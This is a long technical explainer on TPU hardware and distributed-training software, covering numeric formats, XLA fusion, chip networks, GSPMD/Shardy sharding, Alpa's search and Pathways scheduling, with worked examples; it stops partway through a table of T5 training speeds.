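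Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss, a single number that measures the network's error, by a constant such as 1,024. Gradients grow in proportion to the loss, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 1.024 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold with a small rounding error. Before changing the weight, the program converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 1,024, which gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁸. bfloat16 rounds the original gradient to the same value without scaling.

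*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed that losing these gradients can stop a model from training. An object detector that scored 76.9 per cent in FP32 failed to train in FP16, but scored 77.1 per cent when the loss was multiplied by 8. The paper's image classifiers needed no scaling. Too large a factor pushes other gradients past FP16's maximum of 65,504, so software has to check for overflow, skip the affected updates and adjust the factor. When training runs on many chips, they must all use the same factor.

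In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues at Intel and Facebook (2019) emulated bfloat16 on ordinary hardware and matched FP32 results on image, speech and translation networks without changing any training settings. AlexNet reached 57.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.4 in FP32. They also trace the format to Google's software, which had used it to shrink the data that machines sent each other during training. Google's chip designers thus adopted an existing format, which suited them because a bfloat16 multiplier handles only 8 significant bits, compared with 11 for FP16, and its area grows roughly with the square of that number.

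Because bfloat16 values are coarsely spaced, small weight updates can be lost. For example, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. Training programs therefore usually keep a second copy of the weights in FP32 and apply the updates there.

A less obvious drawback of bfloat16 emerged much later in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding good answers. One program typically generates the answers and another calculates the updates. Both run the same model but do the arithmetic in a different order, so their rounding errors differ and build up over a long answer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, identify bfloat16's rounding as the root cause of the resulting instability. Switching to FP16 nearly removed the mismatch and made training more stable. By the time reinforcement learning begins,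 earlier training has settled how large the model's numbers are, so bfloat16's wider range matters less than FP16's extra precision.

### Operator fusion and fixed shapes

Software has to plan in advance which data to keep close to the TPU's array, because the hardware doesn't select it during a run. On today's TPUs, the XLA compiler does this planning. Google first developed XLA inside TensorFlow, its machine learning framework, and XLA also compiles programs for GPUs and CPUs.

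OpenXLA, the project that now maintains the compiler, calls operator fusion the compiler's most important optimisation. Its example multiplies two arrays y and z, adds a third array x, and sums the result. Without fusion, each step is a separate kernel. For arrays of n numbers, the multiplication reads 2n numbers and writes n, the addition does the same, and the sum reads n, for a total of 7n. A fused kernel reads x, y and z once and keeps the intermediate results on the chip, so it moves only 3n. A memory-bound program could therefore run up to 2.3 times as fast while doing the same arithmetic.

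Kernel fusion speeds up whole networks less when large matrix products dominate their running time. *Automated GPU Kernel Fusion with XLA* (2019), a summary of a EuroLLVM talk, reports speedups of 1.6 times for training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on GPUs and up to 3 times for some internal models. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) explains that the compiler also chooses the tile size for each kernel on a TPU.

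XLA fuses operations according to cautious rules that experienced developers wrote by hand. In *Operator Fusion in XLA*, Snider and Liang (2023) tried different fusion strategies on a small simulation of a pole balancing on a cart and made it up to 10.56 times as fast as their starting version. The simulation consists almost entirely of small operations, so it is close to a best case for fusion.

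Planning ahead requires knowing the size of every tensor. XLA compiles a program for particular shapes, so a new batch size or sentence length means compiling again. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU*, recompiling at every change is too slow, so models with changing shapes suit TPUs badly. The documentation for vLLM, a program for serving language models, describes GPUs as more flexible in this respect.

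Programmers can avoid recompiling by padding inputs with zeros up to a fixed size, but the chip then spends time multiplying zeros. XLA also pads matrices that don't fill the array. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU performance guide*, the array is 128 by 128 in the second to fifth generations and 256 by 256 in the sixth and seventh, as it was in the first. A 300-by-300 weight matrix grows to 384 by 384 on the smaller array, where 61 per cent of the entries are original weights. On the larger array it grows to 512 by 512, and the share falls to 34 per cent.

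Model designers can avoid most of this waste by choosing dimensions that suit the hardware. *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a page in the documentation for MaxText, Google's example code for language models, recommends multiples of 128 where possible. Designers therefore now also adapt their networks to the TPU, which Google first built to suit its own networks.

### Links between chips

Training a large model takes many chips, which must repeatedly combine their results, for example by summing gradients. This is a collective operation, a communication step that involves a whole group of chips. TPUs built for training have direct links to their neighbours for this purpose. The second and third generations formed a two-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, and Google's largest systems since the fourth generation have used three dimensions. Each row of a torus is a ring,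 so chips can add up gradients by passing partial sums to the next chip.

ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives each training chip's bandwidth as 19.2 trillion bits per second over the links within its group and 400 billion over the ordinary network beyond it, a ratio of 48. Speed therefore depends heavily on how programmers split a model across the chips.

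A torus is less suitable when distant chips need to exchange data. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate the longest route between 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16. Because the edges connect, a message travels at most halfway round each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only a few of many sub-networks, may need to move data between any two chips. To serve these models, Google introduced a network called Boardfly, which connects four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and up to 36 groups, with direct links between groups. Its longest route takes seven hops. Google says Boardfly cuts communication delay by up to 50 per cent, less than the 56 per cent reduction in hops.

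### The eighth generation

Google introduced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for serving models.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly |

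The roofline model explains the division. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight for each user, and a 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, so each user in a batch adds four operations per byte. Not counting the memory traffic for each user's text, TPU 8i reaches its ridge point at about 290 users and TPU 8t at about 480, whereas the first TPU needed 1,350 requests to reach its ridge point. TPU 8i also has more on-chip memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model does not have to reprocess earlier text for each new token.

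Gupta and Mugazambi report that, compared with the seventh-generation Ironwood, TPU 8t improves performance per dollar by up to 2.7 times for training and TPU 8i by up to 80 per cent for serving. These are the manufacturer's figures, and "up to" means that typical gains may be smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the new chips still trail Nvidia's and AMD's in raw specifications. Comparing single chips leaves out their price and the network between them, where much of Google's design effort went.

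Vahdat (2026) announced two more versions on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Later that month, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest generation available.

### Designing for future models

The first TPU's designers had to guess how developers would use it, and they overestimated the batch size. They made the on-chip memory large enough for fully connected networks to process 2,048 requests at a time. Developers preferred quick answers, and the two fully connected networks in Google's comparison ran with batches of 200 and 168. One team tightened its time limit from 10 to 7 milliseconds when it moved its program to the TPU. The chip was still far faster than the alternatives, even with most of its multipliers idle, because each multiplier needed so few resources that Google could include a great many.

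Because the schedule was short, the designers also left out support for sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, as well as many energy-saving features. At a tenth of its full load, the TPU still drew 88 per cent of its full power, compared with 56 per cent for the CPU.

The array itself lasted because later networks also relied on multiplying large matrices. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, two years after Google deployed the first TPU. Most of the transformer's arithmetic is large matrix multiplication. A successful new design built mostly from small, irregular operations would have made little use of the array.

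In the strict sense, Google co-designed the first chip more with its software than with its networks. The networks already existed, but the designers chose the size of the on-chip memory partly to simplify the compiler. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, describes a closer partnership with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google sized TPU 8i's on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models and designed Boardfly for the communication those models need. In these examples the chip was fitted to the models, and Vahdat names no model that DeepMind changed to suit the chip.

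Google also had to predict, several years ahead, that demand for serving models would justify a separate chip. Making two chips means forecasting how many of each type customers will need. To limit the risk of a wrong forecast, Google made both able to train and serve models, though each is less efficient at the task the other was designed for.

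## How GSPMD's compiler splits one model across thousands of chips

XLA began as a compiler for a single chip, but large models need many. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. One core of Google's TPUv3 has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Splitting a model across chips requires deciding which chip stores which numbers and when the chips exchange them. GSPMD, an extension of XLA that Google described in 2021, automates most of this. Programmers write the model as if for one large chip and mark how to divide a few of its tensors, and the compiler works out how to divide the rest and when the chips must exchange data.

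### Data, within-layer and pipeline parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. The chips add up their gradients before each update, so the copies stay identical. This works well for models that fit on one chip, but the number of chips can't exceed the number of examples in a batch. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) points out that utilisation falls before that limit, because each chip's share of the batch becomes too small.

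Within-layer parallelism, or tensor parallelism, splits the weight matrices. Each chip does part of a layer's multiplication, and the chips combine their results. Pipeline parallelism instead places successive groups of layers, or stages, on different chips. To keep the stages busy, the program cuts each batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. The last stage is still idle until the first microbatch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one does.

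The two methods put very different loads on the network. If eight GPUs share every layer of a transformer, then by Narayanan and colleagues' formula each GPU communicates about seven times the size of the layer's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) for every layer and microbatch. A pipeline stage sends data of that size only once in each direction per microbatch, however many layers it contains.

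At first, engineers wrote such divisions into the model's own code, as in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's program for training transformers. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a simple function to every number and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Megatron-LM gives each GPU some of A's columns and the matching rows of B. Each GPU can then apply the function without data from the others, and the GPUs add their results together only once, after multiplying by B. If they held rows of A instead, they would also have to add their results before applying the function, because applying it to each partial result and then adding gives a different answer. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports using this scheme to train a model with 8.3 billion weights on 512 GPUs at 76 per cent of the speed that perfect scaling would give.

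The scheme takes a few lines of code but suits only one kind of layer. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee et al., 2020) reports that, for other models, engineers had to coordinate the communication between chips by hand or move their code to a special framework, and that changing a model's design meant changing the communication too.

### GShard and a translation model with 600 billion weights

GShard, GSPMD's predecessor at Google, separates the model from the plan for dividing it. A programmer marks a tensor as "split", naming a dimension and a number of pieces, or as "replicate", which puts a full copy on every chip. The rest of the program handles full-sized tensors. An extension of the XLA compiler uses these marks to produce the program that the chips run.

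Lepikhin and colleagues used it for a mixture-of-experts model that translates 100 languages into English. In every second layer, up to 2,048 separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace the usual one, and each token goes to at most two of them. In the largest version, each of 2,048 TPUv3 cores held one expert from each of these layers, while the other layers used data parallelism. The cores therefore had to switch from dividing the work by example to dividing it by expert and back, using an all-to-all exchange in which every core sends a different piece of data to every other core.

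On a two-dimensional TPU network, the time for this exchange grows with the square root of the number of cores. If D cores each send a fixed amount of data, every piece crosses about √D links, and about D links share the traffic, so the time is proportional to D × √D ÷ D = √D. Going from 128 to 2,048 cores should therefore make the exchange take four times as long. In measurements it took about 3.75 times as long, and its share of the time in these layers rose from 16 to 36 per cent.

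The designers also adapted the model to the chip and the compiler. They selected the tokens for each expert by multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones instead of using a lookup, which takes more arithmetic but suits the TPU's array. Each expert accepts a fixed number of tokens, and a token skips the expert layer if both its experts are full. This limit was meant to balance the load, but it also gives XLA the fixed shapes it requires. One team designed the model and the compiler extension together, so this was co-design in the strict sense, although the chip already existed.

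Training the mixture-of-experts model took four days, or 22 core-years. A conventional model with 2.3 billion weights took about six weeks on the same number of cores, or 235 core-years, and scored 36.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 44.3 for the mixture-of-experts model. Much of this gain must come from the mixture-of-experts design. The comparison doesn't isolate the compiler's contribution, which was mainly to make such a model practical to write.

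### One layer on four chips

*GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends GShard's method to many kinds of model. The user arranges the chips in a logical grid, called a device mesh, and assigns each dimension of a tensor to one axis of the mesh or to none. If none of a tensor's dimensions is assigned to an axis, the chips along that axis hold identical copies.

Suppose a layer multiplies a B × D input (B examples with D features each) by a D × F weight matrix. B, D and F all equal 2, and the values are the same as in the systolic-array example. The input has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Four chips form a 2-by-2 mesh with axes X and Y. The user assigns B to X and F to Y.

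| Chip (X, Y) | Input | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | row (1, 2) | column (5, 7) | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 |
| (0, 1) | row (1, 2) | column (6, 8) | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| (1, 0) | row (3, 4) | column (5, 7) | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 |
| (1, 1) | row (3, 4) | column (6, 8) | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 |

Every chip has all the data it needs, so the multiplication requires no communication between chips. Splitting B is data parallelism, and splitting F is within-layer parallelism. Combining them takes only two annotations.

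Splitting D is different, because D is the dimension over which the multiplication adds up its terms. If the user assigns B to X and D to Y, each chip has only half the terms of its sums:

| Chip (X, Y) | Input | Weights | Partial result | After the sum along Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | row (5, 6) | (5, 6) | (19, 22) |
| (0, 1) | 2 | row (7, 8) | (14, 16) | (19, 22) |
| (1, 0) | 3 | row (5, 6) | (15, 18) | (43, 50) |
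| (1, 1) | 4 | row (7, 8) | (28, 32) | (43, 50) |

The compiler therefore inserts an all-reduce, a collective operation that adds up the partial results and gives every chip in the group the total. Megatron-LM's feed-forward block combines these two cases by splitting its first matrix along F and its second along the dimension that the multiplication sums over.

Chips can also store fewer weights than they compute with. In the first table, two chips hold each weight. If the user also splits the weights' D dimension along X, each chip stores only one weight (5, 6, 7 or 8). Just before the layer runs, chips (0, 0) and (1, 0) copy their weights to each other so that both have the column (5, 7), and the other two chips do the same for (6, 8). This exchange is called an all-gather. The chips then multiply as in the first table and discard the weights they received. During the backward pass, a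 reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and gives each chip only the total for the weight it stores.

### From a few annotations to a whole program

A real model contains thousands of tensors, and users annotate only a few. GSPMD infers the remaining annotations by propagation. Most operations keep some dimensions of their inputs, so the compiler copies how each of those dimensions is divided from input to output, or from output to input. In the first example, the output divides B the same way the input does and F the same way the weights do. The compiler can combine the two divisions because they use different axes of the mesh.

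The compiler passes through the graph repeatedly, alternating between forwards and backwards. By default it keeps the user's annotations, and it changes its own divisions only to make them finer. Since a mesh allows only finitely many refinements, the process must end, and the compiler stops when a pass changes nothing.

The result can depend on the order in which the compiler visits the operations, so GSPMD assigns them priorities. Elementwise operations, which treat each number separately, come first. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero might sit between two matrix multiplications. Without priorities, its input might be split to match the first multiplication and its output to match the second. If those splits differed, the chips would have to exchange data for a trivial operation. With priorities, the function's input and output are split the same way, and any exchange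 happens at a multiplication.

Xu and colleagues deliberately kept these rules simple. Propagation never creates a new way to divide a tensor, so users can predict the result, though it may not be the fastest one possible. Users who want a different result can add another annotation.

GSPMD then writes the per-chip program. It replaces each full-sized operation with one on a single chip's piece of the data, and inserts collective operations where chips need each other's data. All chips run the same program, hence the SPMD (single program, multiple data) in the name, and the program uses the chip's number to find the right piece. Compiling a separate program for each chip would be far too slow, because the graph would grow with the number of chips and the communication channels could grow with the square of that number.

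Because all the chips run the same program, they must also handle tensors of the same shape. If two chips split a tensor with 15 columns, each gets room for eight, and the last column is filler. Before a sum, the program sets the filler to zero so that it can't affect the result. GSPMD produces a valid program for any set of annotations, moving data from one layout to another if necessary. A poor annotation may therefore make the program slower or use more memory, but it doesn't change what the model computes.

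### Dividing a large transformer in two dimensions

For their largest transformers, Xu and colleagues use a mesh of X by Y cores. They split both dimensions of every weight matrix, one along each axis, so each core stores 1/(XY) of the weights. The activations were harder to fit in memory because training has to keep many of them for the backward pass. In one early version, every core worked on the whole batch, and the activation memory per core shrank only with X or with Y. A later version split the batch along X, but the cores along Y still held identical copies of the activations between layers.

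The final scheme also splits those activations by feature along Y. Just before a layer runs, the cores gather the features along Y and the weights along X, and after the layer they use a reduce-scatter to divide the output again. Each core then stores 1/(XY) of every long-lived tensor. The additional gather adds little communication time, because the reduce-scatter replaces a slower all-reduce.

One model in the GSPMD paper has 64 billion weights in 32 layers and ran on 2,048 cores arranged 32 by 64. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each token had 8,192 features of two bytes, so the activations between two layers take about 17 gigabytes. If the cores divided them only along X, each core would hold 1/32, or 537 megabytes. Storing that much for all 32 layers would take 17 gigabytes per core, more than a core's entire memory. In the final scheme, each core holds 8.4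 megabytes per layer, or 268 megabytes for all 32.

The scheme needs seven annotations per transformer layer, four for weights and three for activations. The annotated tensors make up about 0.7 per cent of all tensors in the compiled graph.

### A pipeline as a shifting buffer

In pipeline parallelism, different chips work on different layers. GSPMD can still use a single program if all the stages do the same calculation with different weights, as in a stack of identical transformer layers. The program stores the stages' inputs in one tensor, the shifting buffer, which has an extra dimension for the stage. Each round moves the contents one place along this dimension, puts a new microbatch in the first place, then runs all the stages at once. If the user splits the extra dimension across the mesh, each stage runs on its own chips and the shift becomes a transfer between neighbours.

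With three stages and four microbatches, a batch takes six rounds:

| Round | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | microbatch 1 | filler | filler |
| 2 | microbatch 2 | microbatch 1 | filler |
| 3 | microbatch 3 | microbatch 2 | microbatch 1 |
| 4 | microbatch 4 | microbatch 3 | microbatch 2 |
| 5 | filler | microbatch 4 | microbatch 3 |
| 6 | filler | filler | microbatch 4 |

The chips do not actually stand idle, but calculating with filler is just as useless. With L stages and m microbatches, each stage wastes L − 1 of its m + L − 1 rounds:

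idle fraction = (L − 1) ÷ (m + L − 1)

Here the idle share is 2/6, or a third. For 4 stages and 16 microbatches, the formula gives 16 per cent, and Xu and colleagues measured 15 per cent. Using more microbatches reduces the idle share, as does giving each chip several separated groups of layers instead of one continuous block. On a speech model with 8 stages and 16 microbatches, this circular schedule reduced the idle share from 30 to 9 per cent and the time per training step from 2.8 to 2.3 seconds.

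Pipelining was not always worthwhile on TPUs. For a transformer with 16 billion weights on 256 cores, the best pipeline took 24 per cent longer per example than the two-dimensional scheme. Some of the pipeline's time went on filler, but more went on repeating forward calculations whose results the chips had discarded to save memory.

### Utilisation on TPUs

Xu and colleagues report 50 to 62 per cent utilisation on up to 2,048 TPUv3 cores (1,024 chips), for models with up to a trillion weights. This range describes most of their wide transformers, but other models did worse:

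| Model | Weights (billion) | Mesh | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide transformer, 32 layers | 64 | 8 × 16 | 62.7% |
| Wide transformer, 32 layers | 64 | 32 × 64 | 56.9% |
| Wide transformer, 256 layers | 512 | 32 × 64 | 47.5% |
| Still wider transformer, 128 layers | 1,000 | 32 × 64 | 55.6% |
| Mixture of experts | 577 | 2,048 | 46.8% |
| Narrower transformer, 64 layers | 16 | 8 × 32 | 27.1% |
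| Narrower transformer, 64 layers | 16 | 32 × 8 | 41.3% |

Width helps because, as a layer gets wider, its arithmetic grows faster than the activations its chips exchange, so model designers who use many TPUs have a reason to prefer wide layers. The last two rows describe the same model on the same number of cores. Changing only the mesh's shape raised utilisation by half, and GSPMD leaves the choice of shape to the user.

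Xu and colleagues chose a two-dimensional mesh partly because it matches the TPU network, whose fast links continue from one host machine to the next. In GPU clusters of the time, fast links typically connected only the GPUs within a server. GSPMD could already compile for GPUs, and the team had checked that it gave correct results on them, but they published no large-scale GPU measurements. The good results from splitting individual layers across chips are therefore evidence about TPUs. The co-design was loose on the hardware side, because the team adapted the compiler and mesh to a network that Google had already built.

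### Hand-written plans and automatic search on GPUs

By 2021, Megatron-LM combined all three kinds of parallelism. To train a transformer with a trillion weights on 3,072 Nvidia A100 GPUs, Narayanan and colleagues split each layer over the eight GPUs in a server, ran a pipeline of 64 stages across servers and trained six copies in parallel. This kept the heaviest traffic on the fast links inside each server. The GPUs reached 52 per cent of their peak speed, or about 39 per cent excluding the forward pass that they repeat to save memory. The chips and networks also differ from those used with GSPMD, so comparing the results doesn't show which method is better.

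Narayanan and colleagues chose their plan by rules of thumb, and found that a poor mix of pipeline and within-layer parallelism could halve the speed. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Alpa*, replaced such rules with a search at two levels. Within a pipeline stage, each operation has several possible divisions, and each division has a communication cost. Converting the output of one operation to the layout that the next one needs also costs time. Alpa chooses the set of divisions with the lowest total:

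minimise: communication within operations + conversions between operations

It can leave out the arithmetic, because every permitted division shares the heavy work equally. At the level above, Alpa cuts the model into stages and assigns a group of GPUs to each. With m microbatches, it minimises

total time = sum of all stage times + (m − 1) × time of the slowest stage

Suppose there are ten microbatches and four stages that take 1, 1, 2 and 1 seconds per microbatch. The total time is 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 seconds. Four equal stages of 1.25 seconds would take 5 + 9 × 1.25 = 16.25 seconds for the same amount of work. Once Alpa has a plan, it uses GSPMD to compile each stage.

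Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on eight servers with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs each. On GPT-style transformers with up to 39 billion weights, it matched and sometimes slightly beat Megatron-LM, which they had also tuned. On mixture-of-experts models, it was 3.5 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed library on two servers and 9.7 times as fast on four. DeepSpeed's hand-written plan for these models had no pipeline, so it sent too much data over the slow links between servers. For a large image classifier whose layers vary in shape, no hand-written plan existed, and Alpa reached 80 per cent of perfect scaling on 32 GPUs. Finding and compiling the plan for the 39-billion-weight model took 40 minutes, which is little compared with weeks of training.

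So Alpa's search did not beat a good plan written for the same model and cluster. It helped most where engineers had no such plan. The tests used at most 64 GPUs. Alpa also requires every tensor shape in advance and doesn't choose the number of microbatches itself.

The plans Alpa found also differ from GSPMD's on TPUs. For the GPT-style models, Alpa's pipeline-only version scaled well to 64 GPUs, while within-layer division alone did badly beyond 16 because the servers exchanged data at only 25 billion bits per second. On TPUs, Xu and colleagues had found the two-dimensional scheme faster than a pipeline. The best way to divide a transformer therefore depends on the network between the chips.

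### Shardy and manual control

JAX, a Google library in which many TPU users write their models, has replaced GSPMD with Shardy. According to JAX's migration notes, GSPMD's developers built Shardy with the Google DeepMind team behind another system, PartIR. PartIR users list tactics, such as data parallelism followed by within-layer parallelism, and a later tactic cannot undo an earlier one (Alabed, Belov and colleagues, 2024).

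Like GSPMD, Shardy propagates annotations through the graph, but its output is easier to read. OpenXLA's *Shardy Guide for JAX Users* shows that Shardy keeps the names users give to mesh axes, such as "data" and "model", whereas GSPMD turned them into lists of device numbers. The guide also describes a planned feature that would let users rank their annotations, so that the compiler propagates data parallelism through the whole program first.

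JAX had planned to finish replacing GSPMD with Shardy in March 2026. According to JAX's change log, as cited in *Using the Whole Slice* (Pazienza and El Bani, 2026), Shardy became the default in version 0.7.0 and version 0.12.1 removed the GSPMD partitioner. JAX's *Pallas Changelog* dates version 0.12.1 to 18 November 2026. Some of GSPMD's code may remain in Shardy. OpenXLA originally planned for Shardy to choose how to split the model while GSPMD's code continued to write the per-chip program. OpenXLA's project page, *Shardy*, lists a new component for writing that program only as a plan.

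The change also showed how sensitive propagation is to its rules. The JAX team warned that some models might run more slowly or exceed their memory, because Shardy visits operations in a different order and users had sometimes tuned their annotations to GSPMD's behavior. The team recommended adding more annotations. Google reported equal or better performance for the programs it had already moved, but gave no figures.

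Users still largely have to choose the annotations themselves. *TOAST* (2025), which proposes an automatic alternative, describes users of GSPMD, Shardy and PartIR as relying mainly on trial and error. Pazienza and El Bani ran AlphaFold2, a model that predicts protein structures, on eight TPU chips without annotations, and automatic partitioning didn't speed up individual predictions. Running eight separate predictions in parallel gave 6.5 to 7.9 times the throughput of one chip, though they ran most of their settings only once.

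Recent projects use annotations at various scales. *Cambrian-S* (2025) trained video models on Google's fourth-generation TPUs with GSPMD. In *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026), XLA generated all the communication for a run on four chips. The model limited the choice of mesh because some of its layers divide along their key-value heads and have only four of them, so an eight-way split would fail. These runs are far smaller than those behind the leading models, so they are weak evidence about how the largest laboratories divide their models.

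Similar methods have spread beyond Google's chips. *Libtt* (2026) uses Shardy to divide JAX programs across Tenstorrent's processors. *Hetu v2* (2025) extends GSPMD-style annotations so that different groups of GPUs can divide the same tensor differently. For Huawei's Ascend chips, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses the role of each weight tensor to determine how to split a model, so users don't have to annotate each new model by hand.

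Users can still control any part of a model themselves. JAX's shard_map function lets them write the calculation for one chip, including its collective operations, while the compiler divides the rest of the model. GSPMD had a similar manual mode in 2021. Engineers first used it to avoid inefficient results. Xu and colleagues reported that better compiler optimisations had made most of those uses unnecessary, but the mode had become popular for pipelines.

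Manual control remains in use. According to its *Change log*, JAX rebuilt pmap, its older function for running copies of a program on several chips, on top of shard_map in April 2026. In September it removed a function that made the compiler divide two arrays alike, and directed users to a mode in which the program tracks each array's division explicitly. The Cambrian-S team let GSPMD divide the data, weights and activations, but used a specially written kernel for attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a sequence to one another.

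## How Pathways schedules groups of chips from one controller

GSPMD produces one program for all the chips, but other software has to start that program on each of them, a step called dispatch. A host, an ordinary computer with a few accelerators attached, places a computation in the accelerators' queue. Pathways, a runtime system that Google described in 2022, dispatches work to thousands of TPUs from a single program. In Google's tests, it ran existing models about as fast as the older method, and it also let different chips run different programs.

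### Many controllers or one

In a multi-controller system, every host runs its own copy of the user's program and dispatches work only to its own chips, over a fast link inside the computer called PCIe. The hosts don't need to coordinate because they all issue the same computations in the same order. JAX normally works this way, and so does PyTorch, a machine learning framework widely used on GPUs.

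This design suits SPMD programs but little else. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery et al., 2022) points out that users who need anything beyond standard collective operations have to write the coordination between hosts themselves. Each program also takes exclusive control of its hosts, so other programs can't use the chips it leaves idle.

In a single-controller system, one program, the client, directs all the hosts. The first version of TensorFlow worked this way, splitting the graph of operations into a possibly different piece for each machine. But the client's instructions had to cross the data-centre network, which is typically about ten times slower than PCIe. A host that needed another host's result also began to dispatch its own computation only after that result arrived. These delays added up in a pipeline with many stages.

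TensorFlow also gave each chip's share of a computation its own node in the graph. If a computation on M chips passes data to one on N chips, the graph has M + N nodes and up to M × N edges. With 2,048 chips on each side, it has 4,096 nodes and up to about 4.2 million edges.

### Why chips need a common order

If several programs share the same chips, they can also block one another. Suppose programs A and B both run on chips 1 and 2, and each has to add up numbers from the two chips. Their instructions arrive in different orders:

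| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First in the queue | A | B |
| Second in the queue | B | A |

Suppose two TPU chips must each run programs A and B, and exchange data during both. If chip 1 starts A while chip 2 starts B, each waits for data from the other. A TPU runs one program at a time and can't interrupt it, so neither chip ever gets to its second program. Gang scheduling prevents this deadlock by giving every chip the same order for programs that communicate across chips. If A comes first in both queues, the chips finish A and then run B.

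Multi-controller systems avoid the problem because only one program uses the chips. TensorFlow users could enforce an order within one program, but TensorFlow had no scheduler that covered several programs. GPUs can run several programs at once, but Barham and colleagues argue that gang scheduling still makes them more efficient, since a collective operation can't finish until every chip has joined it.

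### Virtual devices and a compact graph

Pathways divides its chips into islands. Fast direct links connect the TPUs within an island, and the data-centre network connects the islands. A user asks for a number of virtual devices, if necessary in a particular grid shape, and assigns compiled functions to them. A resource manager then chooses the physical chips. In the first version, it gave each virtual device its own chip. Since the user's program doesn't depend on particular chips, Pathways could in principle move it to other chips while it is running, but Barham and colleagues left this for later.

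An example in the Pathways paper uses three functions, each on its own pair of TPUs. Function *a* doubles its input, *b* adds 1 and *c* halves. The program applies *a* to (1, 2), which gives (2, 4). It passes (2, 4) to *b*, which gives (3, 5). It also passes (2, 4) to *c*, which gives (1, 2), and applies *a* again to get (2, 4). The user writes this in a few lines of ordinary Python, and Pathways moves the numbers between the pairs of chips. By default, the client sends a separate request for each of the four function calls. With an optional tracer, Pathways records all four as one graph and runs them after a single request.

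Each node in this graph stands for a whole computation, however many chips share it. Two computations in a row always need four nodes: the input, the two computations and the result. Pathways labels each piece of data with its destination instead of storing an edge for every pair of chips. The client also tracks a divided tensor as one object, so its bookkeeping doesn't grow with the number of chips.

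Each island has one central scheduler, which sets the order for all programs running there. In 2022 it ran computations in the order they arrived.

### Preparing later steps early

Before a chip can run its part of a program, its host has to reserve memory for the inputs, tell the previous host where to send them and prepare the launch. In ordinary asynchronous dispatch, the second host starts preparing as soon as the first has queued its computation, so the preparation overlaps with the first chip's computation. This hides the delay only if the computation takes longer than the preparation.

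With parallel asynchronous dispatch, all the hosts prepare at once. They can because XLA compiles programs for fixed shapes, which lets Pathways work out the size of every input and output before anything runs. Pathways sends the scheduler one message describing the whole group of computations.

Suppose three computations run one after another on different hosts, and each needs 2 milliseconds of preparation. Ignoring the time for moving data, the totals are:

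| Length of each calculation | Hosts prepare in turn | Hosts prepare at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 5 ms | 17 ms | 17 ms |

In the first row, hosts that prepare one after another can start their calculations only after 2, 4 and 6 milliseconds. Hosts that prepare at the same time can start after 2, 2.5 and 3 milliseconds. In the second row, each calculation lasts long enough for the next host to finish preparing in either case.

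Sometimes the size of a computation depends on an earlier result, for example when a model decides during the run how many tokens to send to an expert. Pathways then falls back on preparing the computations one at a time. GShard's fixed limit on the number of tokens per expert avoids this.

### Speed compared with multi-controller JAX

Barham and colleagues first measured dispatch overhead with a computation that involves almost no arithmetic. It sums one number across all the chips and then does one addition. When the user's code launched each computation separately, multi-controller JAX was much faster than Pathways, whose client waited for a reply to each request before sending the next. Merging 128 of these computations into one compiled function removed the difference on up to about 1,000 TPU cores.

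Pathways caught up with JAX when the computation was made longer. The computation had to last 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs with 16 hosts, and 35 milliseconds on 2,048 TPUs with 512 hosts. The overhead therefore grows with the size of the system, but a training step for a large model usually lasts much longer than 35 milliseconds. For example, the speech model in the GSPMD paper needed more than two seconds per step.

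Training speeds for T5, a family of text-processing transformers, were identical:

| Model | Weights | TPU cores | JAX (tokens per second) | Pathways (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 270 million | 32 | 618,000 | 618,000 |
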